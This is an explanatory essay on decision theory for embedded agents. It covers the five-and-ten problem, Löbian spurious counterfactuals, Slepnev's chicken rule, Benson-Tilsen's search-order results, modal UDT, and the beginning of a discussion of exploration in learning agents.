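# Playing chicken with the universe: exploration as a source of counterfactuals for agents that can predict themselves

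## Why can knowing its own action make an agent choose badly?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. Most formal versions place the agent outside the world it acts on, like the player of a video game. They treat the world as a function from actions to outcomes, and the agent chooses well by picking the action with the best outcome. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it might infer its own action as it would any other fact. It can then have no sound way to judge the actions it will not take. One family of remedies makes the agent take, or be ready to take, actions it would otherwise reject. The problem arises even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

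If the agent wants only money and knows everything about its situation, including its own program, it should take the $10. To reach that answer by reasoning, it needs a counterfactual for each bill, an account of what would happen if it took that bill, even though it will take only one of them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this "five-and-ten problem" to show how hard it is to get an account of the rejected bill. *5 and 10*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, describes informally how the agent can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, and infers that $5 must be the larger sum. Some carefully specified programs make this mistake, though no person would.

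The usual way to put numbers on a counterfactual is conditional expected utility, the average utility in the cases where the agent takes the action, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by this quantity. With A for the agent's action and U for the resulting utility, the value of an action a is

E[U | A = a] = Σ u · P(U = u | A = a), where P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

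If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, then P(A = 10) = 0. The numerator is also 0, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. This is not a rare case. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment takes exactly one action, so an accurate enough description gives every other action probability zero. If an agent knows it is about to take the $5, the formula therefore gives it no reason to change its mind.

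### The proof that taking $10 yields nothing

An undefined value is at least easy to notice. When the agent reasons by logical proof it can get a definite answer that is worse than none. Demski and Garrabrant write both the agent and its universe as short programs:

- **A**, the agent, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", with x and y drawn from 0, 5 and 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.
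- **U**, the universe, returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.

Each program can refer to the other and to itself, because a program can contain a coded description of its own text.

The proofs here are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA can also express statements about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. PA is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The "if … then" in the sentences above is the logician's conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So any conditional with a false first part is true, whether or not its second part is.

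The last ingredient is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to prove "if PA proves P, then P" for every sentence P, as an expression of trust in its own proofs. By Löb's theorem it does so only for those P that it proves anyway:

□(□P → P) → □P

If P is a contradiction, "□P → P" is the statement that PA is consistent, so by Löb's theorem PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. In a note announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem appears so often in this literature because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm counts its own output as part of the universe.

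Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then A, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof of the required form with x = 5 and y = 0, and returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A does not return 10, so "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" has a false first part and is true. Both halves of P hold.
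5. Steps 1 to 4 need nothing beyond the text of the two programs, so PA can carry them out itself. It proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

This reasoning is valid. PA also proves, by inspection of U, that if A returns 10 then U returns 10. The two conditionals about the $10 do not contradict each other; together they imply that A does not return 10, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the bad one a spurious counterfactual, meaning a claim about an action's consequences that holds only because the agent does not take the action. Searching longer causes the error here, since A would have taken the $10 by default if its search had been too short to reach the proof. Experience will not correct A either, because it never takes the $10 and so never observes the result.

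People also have absurd beliefs about the options they reject. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier forum version of the same material, Demski grants that someone who knows he will take the $10 may only be able to imagine taking the $5 by imagining he has gone blind. This belief is harmless because he takes the $10 anyway. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and it causes the agent to reject that option.

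### What the proof needs from the agent

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the agent above treats the two bills unequally, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. A fairer design would look for a proven payoff for each bill and then take the better bill. That agent's choice would depend on the order of its search.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out how this can happen. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal for agents whose surroundings may depend on what their algorithm decides as well as on what they physically cause.) His agent follows a model by Vladimir Slepnev and has a provability oracle, an idealised device that reports whether a given sentence has a proof. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and stores the first payoff u for which PA proves "if A takes this action, then U = u". Suppose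 the list for the $10 begins with 0 and the list for the $5 begins with 5. If PA proved that A does not take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields any given payoff, including 0. The agent checks 0 first, so it would store 0 for the $10. It would store the correct 5 for the $5, and so take the $5 and not the $10. PA can formalise this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that A does not take the $10, then A does not take the $10". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that A does not take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If the list for the $10 had begun with 10, the oracle would have confirmed the true payoff at the first query, and the agent would have taken the $10.

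Benson-Tilsen shows that this pattern holds generally in his model. For every action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. The dangerous self-knowledge is therefore specific. PA must be able to prove that the agent would find the spurious proof before the genuine one. Without some such condition, the same steps would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

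Looking at short proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem, where the proof that the $10 yields 10 is short, but it can fail when the universe is harder to compute. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a universe that pays 5 for one action and, for the other, runs a long computation before paying 10. A proof that the second action is better has to trace that computation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay about as short as before. An agent that looks at short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one before the other. The post also notes that if the second action paid 0, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice, so a good choice is no evidence that the agent reasoned well.

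In the post's main example, which has a more adversarial setup, an agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and obeys it if it is valid and shows that some action is best. A supplier program searches for a proof that the $5 action is best. If such a proof exists, the agent will obey it, which makes the claim true because the agent never takes the alternative. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent loses $5 even though the proof it checked is valid.

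A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem comes from using a logical "if" as a counterfactual "if", and that the limits of this substitute are unsurprising. This seems right about the proof, but it doesn't tell us what to use instead. If an agent can prove which action it takes, the other action is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask for a theory of "counterpossibles", hypotheticals whose premise is logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover these. The logical conditional also isn't the only source of trouble, since conditional probability goes wrong without using it.

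### Why a little uncertainty does not repair it

No real agent can be completely sure of its action. Even if it knows its source code exactly, it can't be certain that the hardware will run the code correctly. So P(A = 10) is never exactly zero, and dividing by it is always defined. Does the problem then arise only for idealised agents?

Demski and Garrabrant think uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, for two reasons. First, an agent may be only 95% certain that it faces a five-and-ten problem, and the spurious proof can still go through within that 95%. Second, even where uncertainty makes the counterfactuals well defined, it does not make them reasonable. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. If it takes the best action, then, it is damaged and would pay a significant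 sum to be reset. Conditional expected utility can therefore rate the best action too low.

The rarity of the accident does not affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray hits, which happens once in a billion cases, and the repair then costs it $8. The agent values taking the $10 at the average payoff over the cases in which it does so, which is $10 − $8 = $2. The one-in-a-billion probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of that average, so it cancels. Taking the $5 is worth $5, so the agent takes the $5, and cosmic rays therefore remain the only route to the $10. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the error to the correlations that conditioning includes. These correlations reflect what could in fact cause the agent to take the action, which has no bearing on what the action would lead to.

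In the forum discussion of *Decision Theory*, a commenter called Gurkenglas proposed a more careful version of the suggestion. The agent chooses among mixtures of the two bills, always leaving a tiny probability ε for the one it likes less, and treats its payoff as a linear function of the mixture. If it spuriously believed the $10 was worthless, it would expect 5 − 5ε but get 5 + 5ε, because it sometimes takes the $10, so the belief would refute itself. Garrabrant replied that this is a grain of exploration rather than uncertainty, since the agent actually takes the $10 with some small probability (such deliberate randomness is called epsilon-exploration). Uncertainty about an action the agent never takes would be unjustified.

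He also doubted that the repair works when part of the environment resembles the agent. Suppose two agents with the same source code each face the two bills, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability of taking the $10. Each agent can prove that the two act alike, which makes its payoff 5 + 5p. It can also prove, by a Löbian argument, that its twin takes the $5, which makes its payoff 5 − 5p. If the agents take the $5 by default when their proofs conflict, both take the $5, which completes the Löbian argument. Gurkenglas answered that independent random bits in the two agents would stop either from proving that they act alike, because they would act alike only with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². If that answer works, it depends on the agents actually having random bits, which doubt about their hardware alone would not give them.

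### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own options while deliberating. Isaac Levi summarized the view that it can't as "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that an agent doesn't assign probability zero or one to any option it is choosing among. The strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, is that it assigns no probabilities to those options at all.

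Their arguments rest on the old idea that a probability is a betting rate, meaning the ratio of price to prize at which the agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. Spohn observed that this idea fails for bets on one's own actions. In Rabinowicz's illustration, an agent slightly prefers B to A and would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. It will buy a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, since it can then do A and gain 5. It will decline a bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6, since the gain is only 2. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, so the agent's choices depend on the size of the gain and don't reveal a betting rate.

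Levi argues that an agent should not assign probabilities to the actions it is choosing between. Suppose the agent prefers a to b and is offered a bet that it will do a. It now has four options, because it can do a or b and can accept or refuse the bet. It can make sure of winning by doing a, which it prefers anyway, so it should accept any price up to the full prize. Its betting rate for a is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do a, and then, by the weak thesis, b was never an option. Principles of rational choice would never exclude anything, because every available option would already be a rational one.

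Rabinowicz replies that being ready to do two things together does not imply being ready to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Rabinowicz concedes that bets cannot measure an agent's probabilities for its current options, and takes this to show that probability and betting are less tightly linked than Spohn and Levi assume. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers the motorist example irrelevant because taking action *a* while holding the bet is by hypothesis under the agent's control, so the agent has no reason for doubt. His stronger objection is that probabilities have no use if they play no part in computing expected values. Rabinowicz had already suggested a use for them, which is to let an agent avoid thinking at length about an option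 that looks both unattractive and improbable.

James Joyce defends self-prediction on other grounds. Under the right conditions, an agent's belief about what it will decide is self-fulfilling. The agent can then adopt the belief regardless of its earlier evidence, because adopting it creates the evidence for it. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, says that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the disagreement is verbal, since Joyce counts as a belief what his opponents would count as an intention. They find that both sides accept that an agent may set aside its evidence about what it is likely to do while it is deliberating.

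If Spohn and Levi are right, an agent choosing between the two bills should have no probability P(A = 10) to divide by. It would have to hold its conditional probabilities directly instead of computing them as ratios, and Rabinowicz agrees that a consistent assignment can have gaps of this kind. But this leaves open where sensible conditional probabilities are to come from. A norm against self-prediction also needs some mechanism to enforce it, because a program can't become ignorant of its own action just because it ought to be. An agent that knows its source code and reasons in PA may be able to prove what it will do, and standard Bayesian agents, as Demski and Garrabrant remark, give probability 1 to every logical truth.

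If Rabinowicz and Joyce are right, an agent may predict its own action, but it then needs reasonable expectations about options it considers very unlikely. The agent in the cosmic-ray case lacks these expectations. Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs are also uncomfortably similar to the Löbian proof, where a sentence is true because the agent can prove it. But Joyce's agent settles on a belief about its decision by considering which action seems better, while program A acts on whatever proof its search finds. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Vladimir Nesov claims that programs have a freedom like that of Joyce's agent, since nothing compels an agent to affirm what it has inferred about its own action. It may do the opposite, and so ensure that the situation in which it drew the inference was never real. The chicken rule implements this freedom by making an agent immediately take any action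 it can prove it will not take. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a human counterpart, a man called Bob who is determined to defy whatever forecast a machine shows him. Either the machine's forecast is wrong or Bob fails to defy it, and the dilemma remains if Bob makes the forecast himself.

The same questions arise more sharply when something else forecasts the agent's action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. The problem also includes a predictor, a part of the environment that forecasts the agent's action and whose forecast affects the payoff. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The predictor is almost always right, so agents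 who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000 and agents who take both usually leave with $1,000, even though their choice cannot change what the boxes hold.

Conditional expected utility favours the single box. Causal decision theory, which rates an action only by what it brings about, favours taking both. Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem. The conflict between the theories depends, he says, on probabilities for the predictor's forecasts and for the agent's choice given each forecast, and these fix the probability of the choice itself:

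P(one box) = P(one box | forecast of one) · P(forecast of one) + P(one box | forecast of two) · P(forecast of two).

Joyce thinks the problem is genuine and is a counterexample to evidential decision theory. Levi's way of avoiding the problem seems harder to use when the agent is a program, because a predictor with a copy of the source code can run it to see what it does, whether or not the program predicts its own action.

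## How does the chicken rule work, and when does it guarantee the best action?

A predictor that runs a copy of the agent is easy to write as a program. Vladimir Slepnev did so in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which treats Newcomb's problem as a universe program U that calls the agent's program A twice. A returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The first call is the forecast, by which U fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The second call is the actual choice, after which U pays out whatever is in the boxes that A took. A has the source code of both programs and a provability oracle for a formal system such as PA. It decides in three steps:

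1. If PA proves "A does not return a" for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u for which PA proves "if A returns a, then U returns u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. The name refers to the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. He credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. In the comments, Nesov says he had worked out the rule itself some months earlier, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev brought up a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result there.

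### Why the agent takes one box

The proof needs two lemmas. By Lemma 1, PA proves that if A returns 1 then U returns 1,000,000, and that if A returns 2 then U returns 1,000. Both conditionals follow from the text of U alone. U calls A twice, and both calls return the same answer whatever A is, so the forecast always matches the choice.

By Lemma 2, PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "if A returns 1 then U returns 42". PA also proves that U returns 1,000,000 if A returns 1, so it would prove that A does not return 1. A would find that proof in step 1 and return 1, making the proved statement false. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so PA does not prove the payoff of 42. The same argument rules out every wrong payoff for taking both boxes. The agent therefore finds $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two in step 2, and takes one box in step 3.

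Slepnev first wrote that the false proof would make PA inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. He needs the stronger assumption that PA is sound because of the order of the checks in step 1. Suppose A checks action 1 first and action 2 second. A proof that A does not return 1 would make PA inconsistent, because PA can also prove from A's program that A returns 1 in response. But a proof that A does not return 2 leads only to a proof in PA that PA is inconsistent. This false theorem would make PA unsound but not inconsistent.

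Step 1 makes A take an action only when PA has proved that A will not take it. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, which cannot happen if PA is sound. So no such proof exists, and A reaches step 2 with no action ruled out by a proof in PA.

The argument above that A takes one box depends on PA being sound, which PA cannot prove. Slepnev confirms in the comments that PA cannot prove Lemma 2. Someone who trusts PA can therefore know that A takes one box, but A cannot know this because it reasons only inside PA.

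Nesov describes the gain as a coherent theory of consequences for each action, including those A will not take. PA never proves that A avoids a, so adding "A returns a" to PA as an axiom produces a consistent theory. He soon decided that this was less remarkable than he had thought, because one could get the same effect by replacing A, everywhere in the universe, with an equivalent program too opaque for PA to analyse. But someone would first have to find every copy of A, which is a large part of the original problem. Slepnev's agent doesn't need a list of its copies. If PA can prove that some scrambled universe program is equivalent to U, the agent will act in it as it does in U.

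The proof also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with the same program and the same payoffs. Each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. PA proves that identical programs return the same action, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

Slepnev uses the model to define "optimal" relative to a formal system. If an action is provably best in PA, the agent takes it. If PA assigns no definite payoff to some action, step 2 fails and the model doesn't determine which action to take. A reader proposed scoring such actions as zero. Slepnev agreed that this variant would run but didn't want to call it optimal, because unprovable payoffs often arise in games between unlike players, for which he had no good solution.

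### Which search orders are safe?

Benson-Tilsen asked whether the order of the search could protect agents that have no explicit chicken rule. His agent stores, for each action, either the true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list. It takes the $5 bill if the lists begin with 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill.

His main theorem gives the action the agent will take for any choice of lists. Write uᵢ for the true payoff of action i and fᵢ for the first payoff on its list. Leaving ties aside, action k dominates action i if both uₖ and fₖ are greater than fᵢ. A proof that the agent avoids i would then be self-fulfilling, because the agent would store fᵢ for i and a higher value, either uₖ or fₖ, for k. An action is safe if it dominates every action with a better true payoff and no action with a worse true payoff dominates it. Exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes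 it. With the lists above, the $5 bill dominates the $10 bill, because its true payoff and first-listed payoff are both 5 and the first payoff listed for the $10 is 0. Taking the $5 is therefore the safe action.

We can now add ∞, a symbol that ranks above every real payoff, to the start of both lists. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, it would also prove "if the agent takes the $10, then U = ∞", and the agent would store ∞ for the $10. The agent would then take an action with ∞ stored for it, but PA has always proved that the agent will not take such an action. This cannot happen if PA is sound, so neither proof exists. The agent finds the true payoffs and takes the $10. If there is a highest possible payoff, it can replace ∞, so both lists in this example could begin with 10.

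Beginning every list with such a value has the same effect as the chicken rule, because it makes any action that the agent provably avoids look irresistible. Benson-Tilsen proves as a corollary that no other search strategy guarantees the best available payoff to an agent of this kind that knows only its actions and the possible outcomes. His proof starts from the action with the lowest first entry. Suppose that entry is 50, and another action's first entry and true payoff are both 60. The second action dominates the first, so the agent never takes the first, even in a universe where it pays a million.

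The argument requires that the neglected payoff can exceed the one the agent settles for, so there can be exceptions when very few payoffs are possible. Suppose that there are two actions, that the only payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and that ties go to the second action, as they do under Benson-Tilsen's rule. Lists beginning with 10 for the first action and 5 for the second are then also safe. The agent would reject the second action because of a spurious 5 only if it had stored a 10 for the first. If that 10 is genuine, the agent has lost nothing, and if it is spurious, the agent takes an action that PA has proved it avoids. The corollary is best read as a claim about cases where the possible payoffs are less limited.

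The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions about the agent and the universe. The agent has finitely many actions, a provability oracle and a sound proof system. The universe is "behavioral", meaning that two agents who take the same action get the same payoff, and "transparent", meaning that PA can prove the payoff each action would really give. Benson-Tilsen later extended the argument to agents that use their proofs in any way, so long as they always reach a decision. If such an agent isn't committed to taking action a when it learns that it provably avoids a, PA can prove that its program lacks this commitment, and a Löbian argument can then prove that the agent avoids a. In a simple universe where a has the largest reward, the agent misses that reward. An agent that does best in all simple universes must therefore play chicken against each of its actions, one after another.

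### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated his approach in provability logic, where □ means "PA proves". This version is called modal UDT. Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how to translate between such formulas and programs with an oracle.

Modal UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and takes the first one for which PA proves that taking it leads to that outcome. If no action passes this check for any outcome, it takes a default action.

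Fallenstein's example is a universe that returns 10 if A takes action a₁ and 5 otherwise. Let p be the sentence "A takes a₁". The agent's default is a₂, and it takes a₁ exactly when PA proves "if A takes a₁, then U returns 10". By the text of U, "U returns 10" is equivalent to p. Substituting gives

p ↔ □(p → p).

PA proves "if p then p" for any p, so the right-hand side is true and the agent takes a₁. More complicated agents give more complicated equations, but the agent's action still appears on the right only inside a □. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that every such equation has a solution and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Fallenstein believes that an ordinary program could find the solution and check whether it is true, which would let us calculate the agent's choice even though no computer could implement its oracle.

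Modal UDT doesn't need a separate chicken step because its search order has the same effect. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. Then PA also proves, spuriously, that a leads to the best outcome. The agent will therefore find at least one action that provably leads to the best outcome in its first round of questions, and it will take the first such action it finds. Because PA is sound and the agent takes that action, it gets the best outcome, so spurious counterfactuals can arise only when they do no harm.

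Fallenstein's example contains a spurious proof that is harmless because the agent never gets as far as using it. PA proves that the agent takes a₁ and therefore does not take a₂, so it also proves "if A takes a₂, then U returns 10". Unlike Slepnev's original agent, modal UDT can sometimes prove what it will do.

Fallenstein also proved an optimality theorem for modal UDT on "provably extensional" problems, in which PA proves that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.

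For the proof, let φ be the true table of actions and outcomes. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. If it stopped earlier, at a better outcome, it would take the corresponding action and, because PA with φ is sound, receive an outcome better than any agent can attain, which is impossible.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the theorem does not require giving the agent the answers as a tailored axiom, an assumption that may seem to make the theorem trivial. Adding a sufficiently strong statement of consistency is enough. These statements form a series that begins with "PA is consistent" and continues with "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent", and how far along it one must go depends on the problem.

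No single version of the agent does best on every extensional problem. For any fixed agent, there is a universe that punishes whoever acts as that agent does and rewards everyone else. This problem is extensional because the payoff depends only on the action, but the fixed agent is always punished, while some very simple program gets the reward. The theorem avoids this counterexample by letting the proof system vary with the problem. As *Third-person counterfactuals* explains, the theorem also compares modal UDT with other agents that might have stood in its place, whereas a deliberating agent compares the actions it could take itself.

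The condition on payoffs excludes some predictors. The predictor in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program, so the payoff depends only on what the agent does. A predictor might instead reason about the agent in PA. Suppose an agent has two actions, *a* and *b*, and one universe pays out if PA proves that the agent takes *a*, while another pays out if PA proves that it takes *b*. An agent that always takes *a* wins in the first universe, and one that always takes *b* wins in the second. No modal agent wins in both, even though modal agents know which universe they are in.

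The obstacle is again that PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the oracle would answer yes to every question. An agent whose choice depends only on the oracle's answers would then act the same way in both universes, and PA can prove this conditional. To win in both, the agent needs PA to prove that the agent takes a in one and b in the other. But PA could then conclude from the difference in actions that PA is consistent, which a consistent PA cannot prove. Fallenstein also found a universe of this proof-based kind in which modal UDT does not take the better action.

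### Agents without an oracle

No computer can have a provability oracle, since answering every question about what PA proves would also solve the halting problem. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012), the first agents of this kind had time limits, and the oracle came in as a way to avoid choosing the limit arbitrarily. (Slepnev posts as cousin_it.)

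If A is an ordinary program that halts and has no oracle, PA can prove what it returns, because a proof can follow the computation step by step. We can therefore only require that A not find that proof, or any other proof that rules out one of its actions, before it decides.

A limit on the length of proofs doesn't ensure this by itself. Slepnev complains that such a limit is a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the universe program. But an agent that searches without a limit, and stops when it has a payoff for each action, may stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the genuine one. One reader suggested dismissing a conditional as silly if its shortest proof works by disproving its first part. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the details of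 the order in which the agent finds proofs.

In 2012 Nesov described a version of the chicken rule that needs no oracle, which he called the finite diagonal step. In Newcomb's problem, the two genuine conditionals have proofs that use only the text of U. Suppose these proofs have length at most L and the agent examines proofs in order of length. Then it will have found both proofs, and made its decision, by some step N. Before it considers any payoffs, the agent runs its proof search for M steps, with M larger than N. If it finds a proof about its own action in those M steps, it acts to make the proof's conclusion false.

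M has to be larger than N to rule out spurious proofs within the first N steps. Suppose the agent could find a spurious proof of "if A returns 1 then U returns 0" within N steps. This proof would also have length at most L. Combining it with the genuine proof that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 would give a proof that A does not return 1, and this combined proof would be only a little longer than 2L. If M is large enough to cover all proofs of that length, the agent finds it in its preliminary search and returns 1, so PA has proved something false. Therefore, if PA is sound, there is no spurious proof to find within the first N steps, and the agent takes one box.

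This protects the agent just as the oracle did, but someone must know L in advance. L is easy to estimate in Newcomb's problem, but harder in a universe like the one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which runs a long computation before it returns the payoff for the better action. A designer who underestimates the length of that computation will set M too low, and a spurious proof may then turn up after the preliminary search ends but before the genuine proof appears. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a counterpart of Fallenstein's optimality theorem for agents with bounded proofs.

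### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

Step 1 of Slepnev's algorithm does not specify which action the agent should check first. In 2013 a forum contributor called Karl showed that the order matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though a sound agent never acts on the check. In Karl's example, Ann first checks for a proof that she does not defect, and Bob first checks for a proof that he does not cooperate. Their algorithms are otherwise identical. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but when they play each other, Ann breaks down at step 2.

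PA cannot prove that it is consistent, so whatever it does prove must also hold if it is inconsistent. In that case the oracle answers yes to everything, and each agent immediately takes the first action it checks, so Ann defects and Bob cooperates. She gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, and he gets 0, the lowest. Therefore 5 is the only payoff PA could prove for Ann's defecting, and 0 is the only one it could prove for Bob's cooperating.

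If PA proved that defecting pays Ann 5, she would defect, because no other action could look better. Her payoff would then have to be 5, so Bob would have to cooperate. But Bob won't cooperate when the only provable payoff for cooperating is the lowest in the game. So PA does not prove that defecting pays Ann 5. Ann therefore has no proven payoff for defecting and cannot complete step 2.

Karl concludes from this that, in general, the only payoff PA can prove for the first action an agent checks is the one the action would bring if PA were inconsistent. The chicken rule therefore has an effect even though the agent never acts on it in reality, because the agent does act on it in the imaginary cases that limit what PA can prove.

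This is a serious problem for extending Slepnev's agent to games between different players. It doesn't affect his result for Newcomb's problem, because the text of U fixes the payoffs there whether or not PA is consistent. Slepnev replied that he had claimed cooperation only for identical agents. Ann's situation also doesn't meet the conditions of the later theorems, because Bob reasons in PA about what she will do, so her payoff depends on what PA can prove about her as well as on her action.

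### An agent that pictures its choice

Chris Leong raises a different objection in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*. Suppose an agent pictures the number it is about to choose just before choosing it, and at no other time. The agent will in fact choose the $5. One might use scans of its brain to prove that it pictures a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. One could also prove that if it chooses the $10, it pictures a 10. Assuming that it chooses the $10 then implies that it pictures both a 5 and a 10, which contradicts the fact that it pictures only one number. From this contradiction one can derive any payoff for the $10. Leong argues that the chicken rule does not prevent this, because the agent proves things only about a correlate of its choice, not the choice itself.

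But his premises already settle the choice. Suppose that PA proves both of these:

- the agent pictures a 5 and does not picture a 10;
- if the agent chooses the $10, it pictures a 10.

The two premises imply in one step that the agent does not choose the $10. Slepnev's agent asks its oracle whether any proof of this sentence exists, even one that nobody has written down. The oracle answers yes, so the agent takes the $10. One of the premises must then be false, so a sound PA could not have proved both. More generally, deriving a contradiction from "the agent chooses the $10" proves that the agent does not choose it, which triggers the chicken rule.

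One might answer that the scans are evidence for an outside observer, not theorems of the agent's proof system, so the agent cannot use them to derive the spurious payoff either. If someone adds the scans to the system as axioms, the chicken rule applies to whatever follows from them. The same answer covers Leong's second example, which replaces proofs about a mental image with proofs about a predictor's forecast.

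Leong's case partly applies to agents without an oracle. The proof that the agent avoids the $10 may be slightly longer than the spurious proof about its payoff, and a search that stopped between those two lengths would find only the spurious proof. Nesov's extra margin, from N to M, protects against this.

Leong also calls the chicken rule a hack because it removes one contradiction without providing a general way to construct counterfactuals. He seems to be right. Karl's example shows that even when the rule removes the spurious proofs it was meant to remove, the remaining proofs can depend on what the agent would do if arithmetic were inconsistent, which is a poor basis for judging an action.

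### Does the agent sabotage its self-knowledge?

Benson-Tilsen shows that the rule is necessary, but he is uneasy about it. An agent that plays chicken seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and he isn't sure that it would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. He takes his corollary as a small piece of evidence that this may be unavoidable for agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. He sees this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic, since they might be able to consider what would follow if a computation gave an output other than its real one.

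The chicken rule limits the agent's self-knowledge only by keeping it from proving that it will or won't take a given action. The agent can still prove what follows if it takes the action, which it needs to know in order to choose. Nesov makes this point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where some predictability helps both players. To cooperate, an agent has to prove "if I cooperate, the other will too", and it may be able to do so without proving that it cooperates. Modal UDT loses even less self-knowledge, because it can sometimes prove its own choice when that choice is the best one.

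However, anyone else who reasons in the same formal system as Slepnev's agent is also unable to prove what the agent will do. This is a problem for any partner that wants an unconditional assurance before it commits itself.

The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in Paul Christiano and colleagues' framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every positive fraction. Conditional expected utility is then no longer 0/0, but the agent still has practically no chance of taking the action and finding out what it does.

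## Why would a learning agent take actions it expects to be worse?

An agent that follows the chicken rule still needs a proof of what each action would lead to. In most problems it can't find one in time, so it has to estimate payoffs from what happened in similar cases. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it gets no experience of the others, and a wrong estimate for one of them may never be corrected. The agent therefore has a reason to take some actions it expects to be worse, to correct such errors.

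### Probabilities as prices

Stating this problem exactly requires a reasoner that can be unsure about mathematics, including what its own program will return. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difficulty in *Logical Induction* with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

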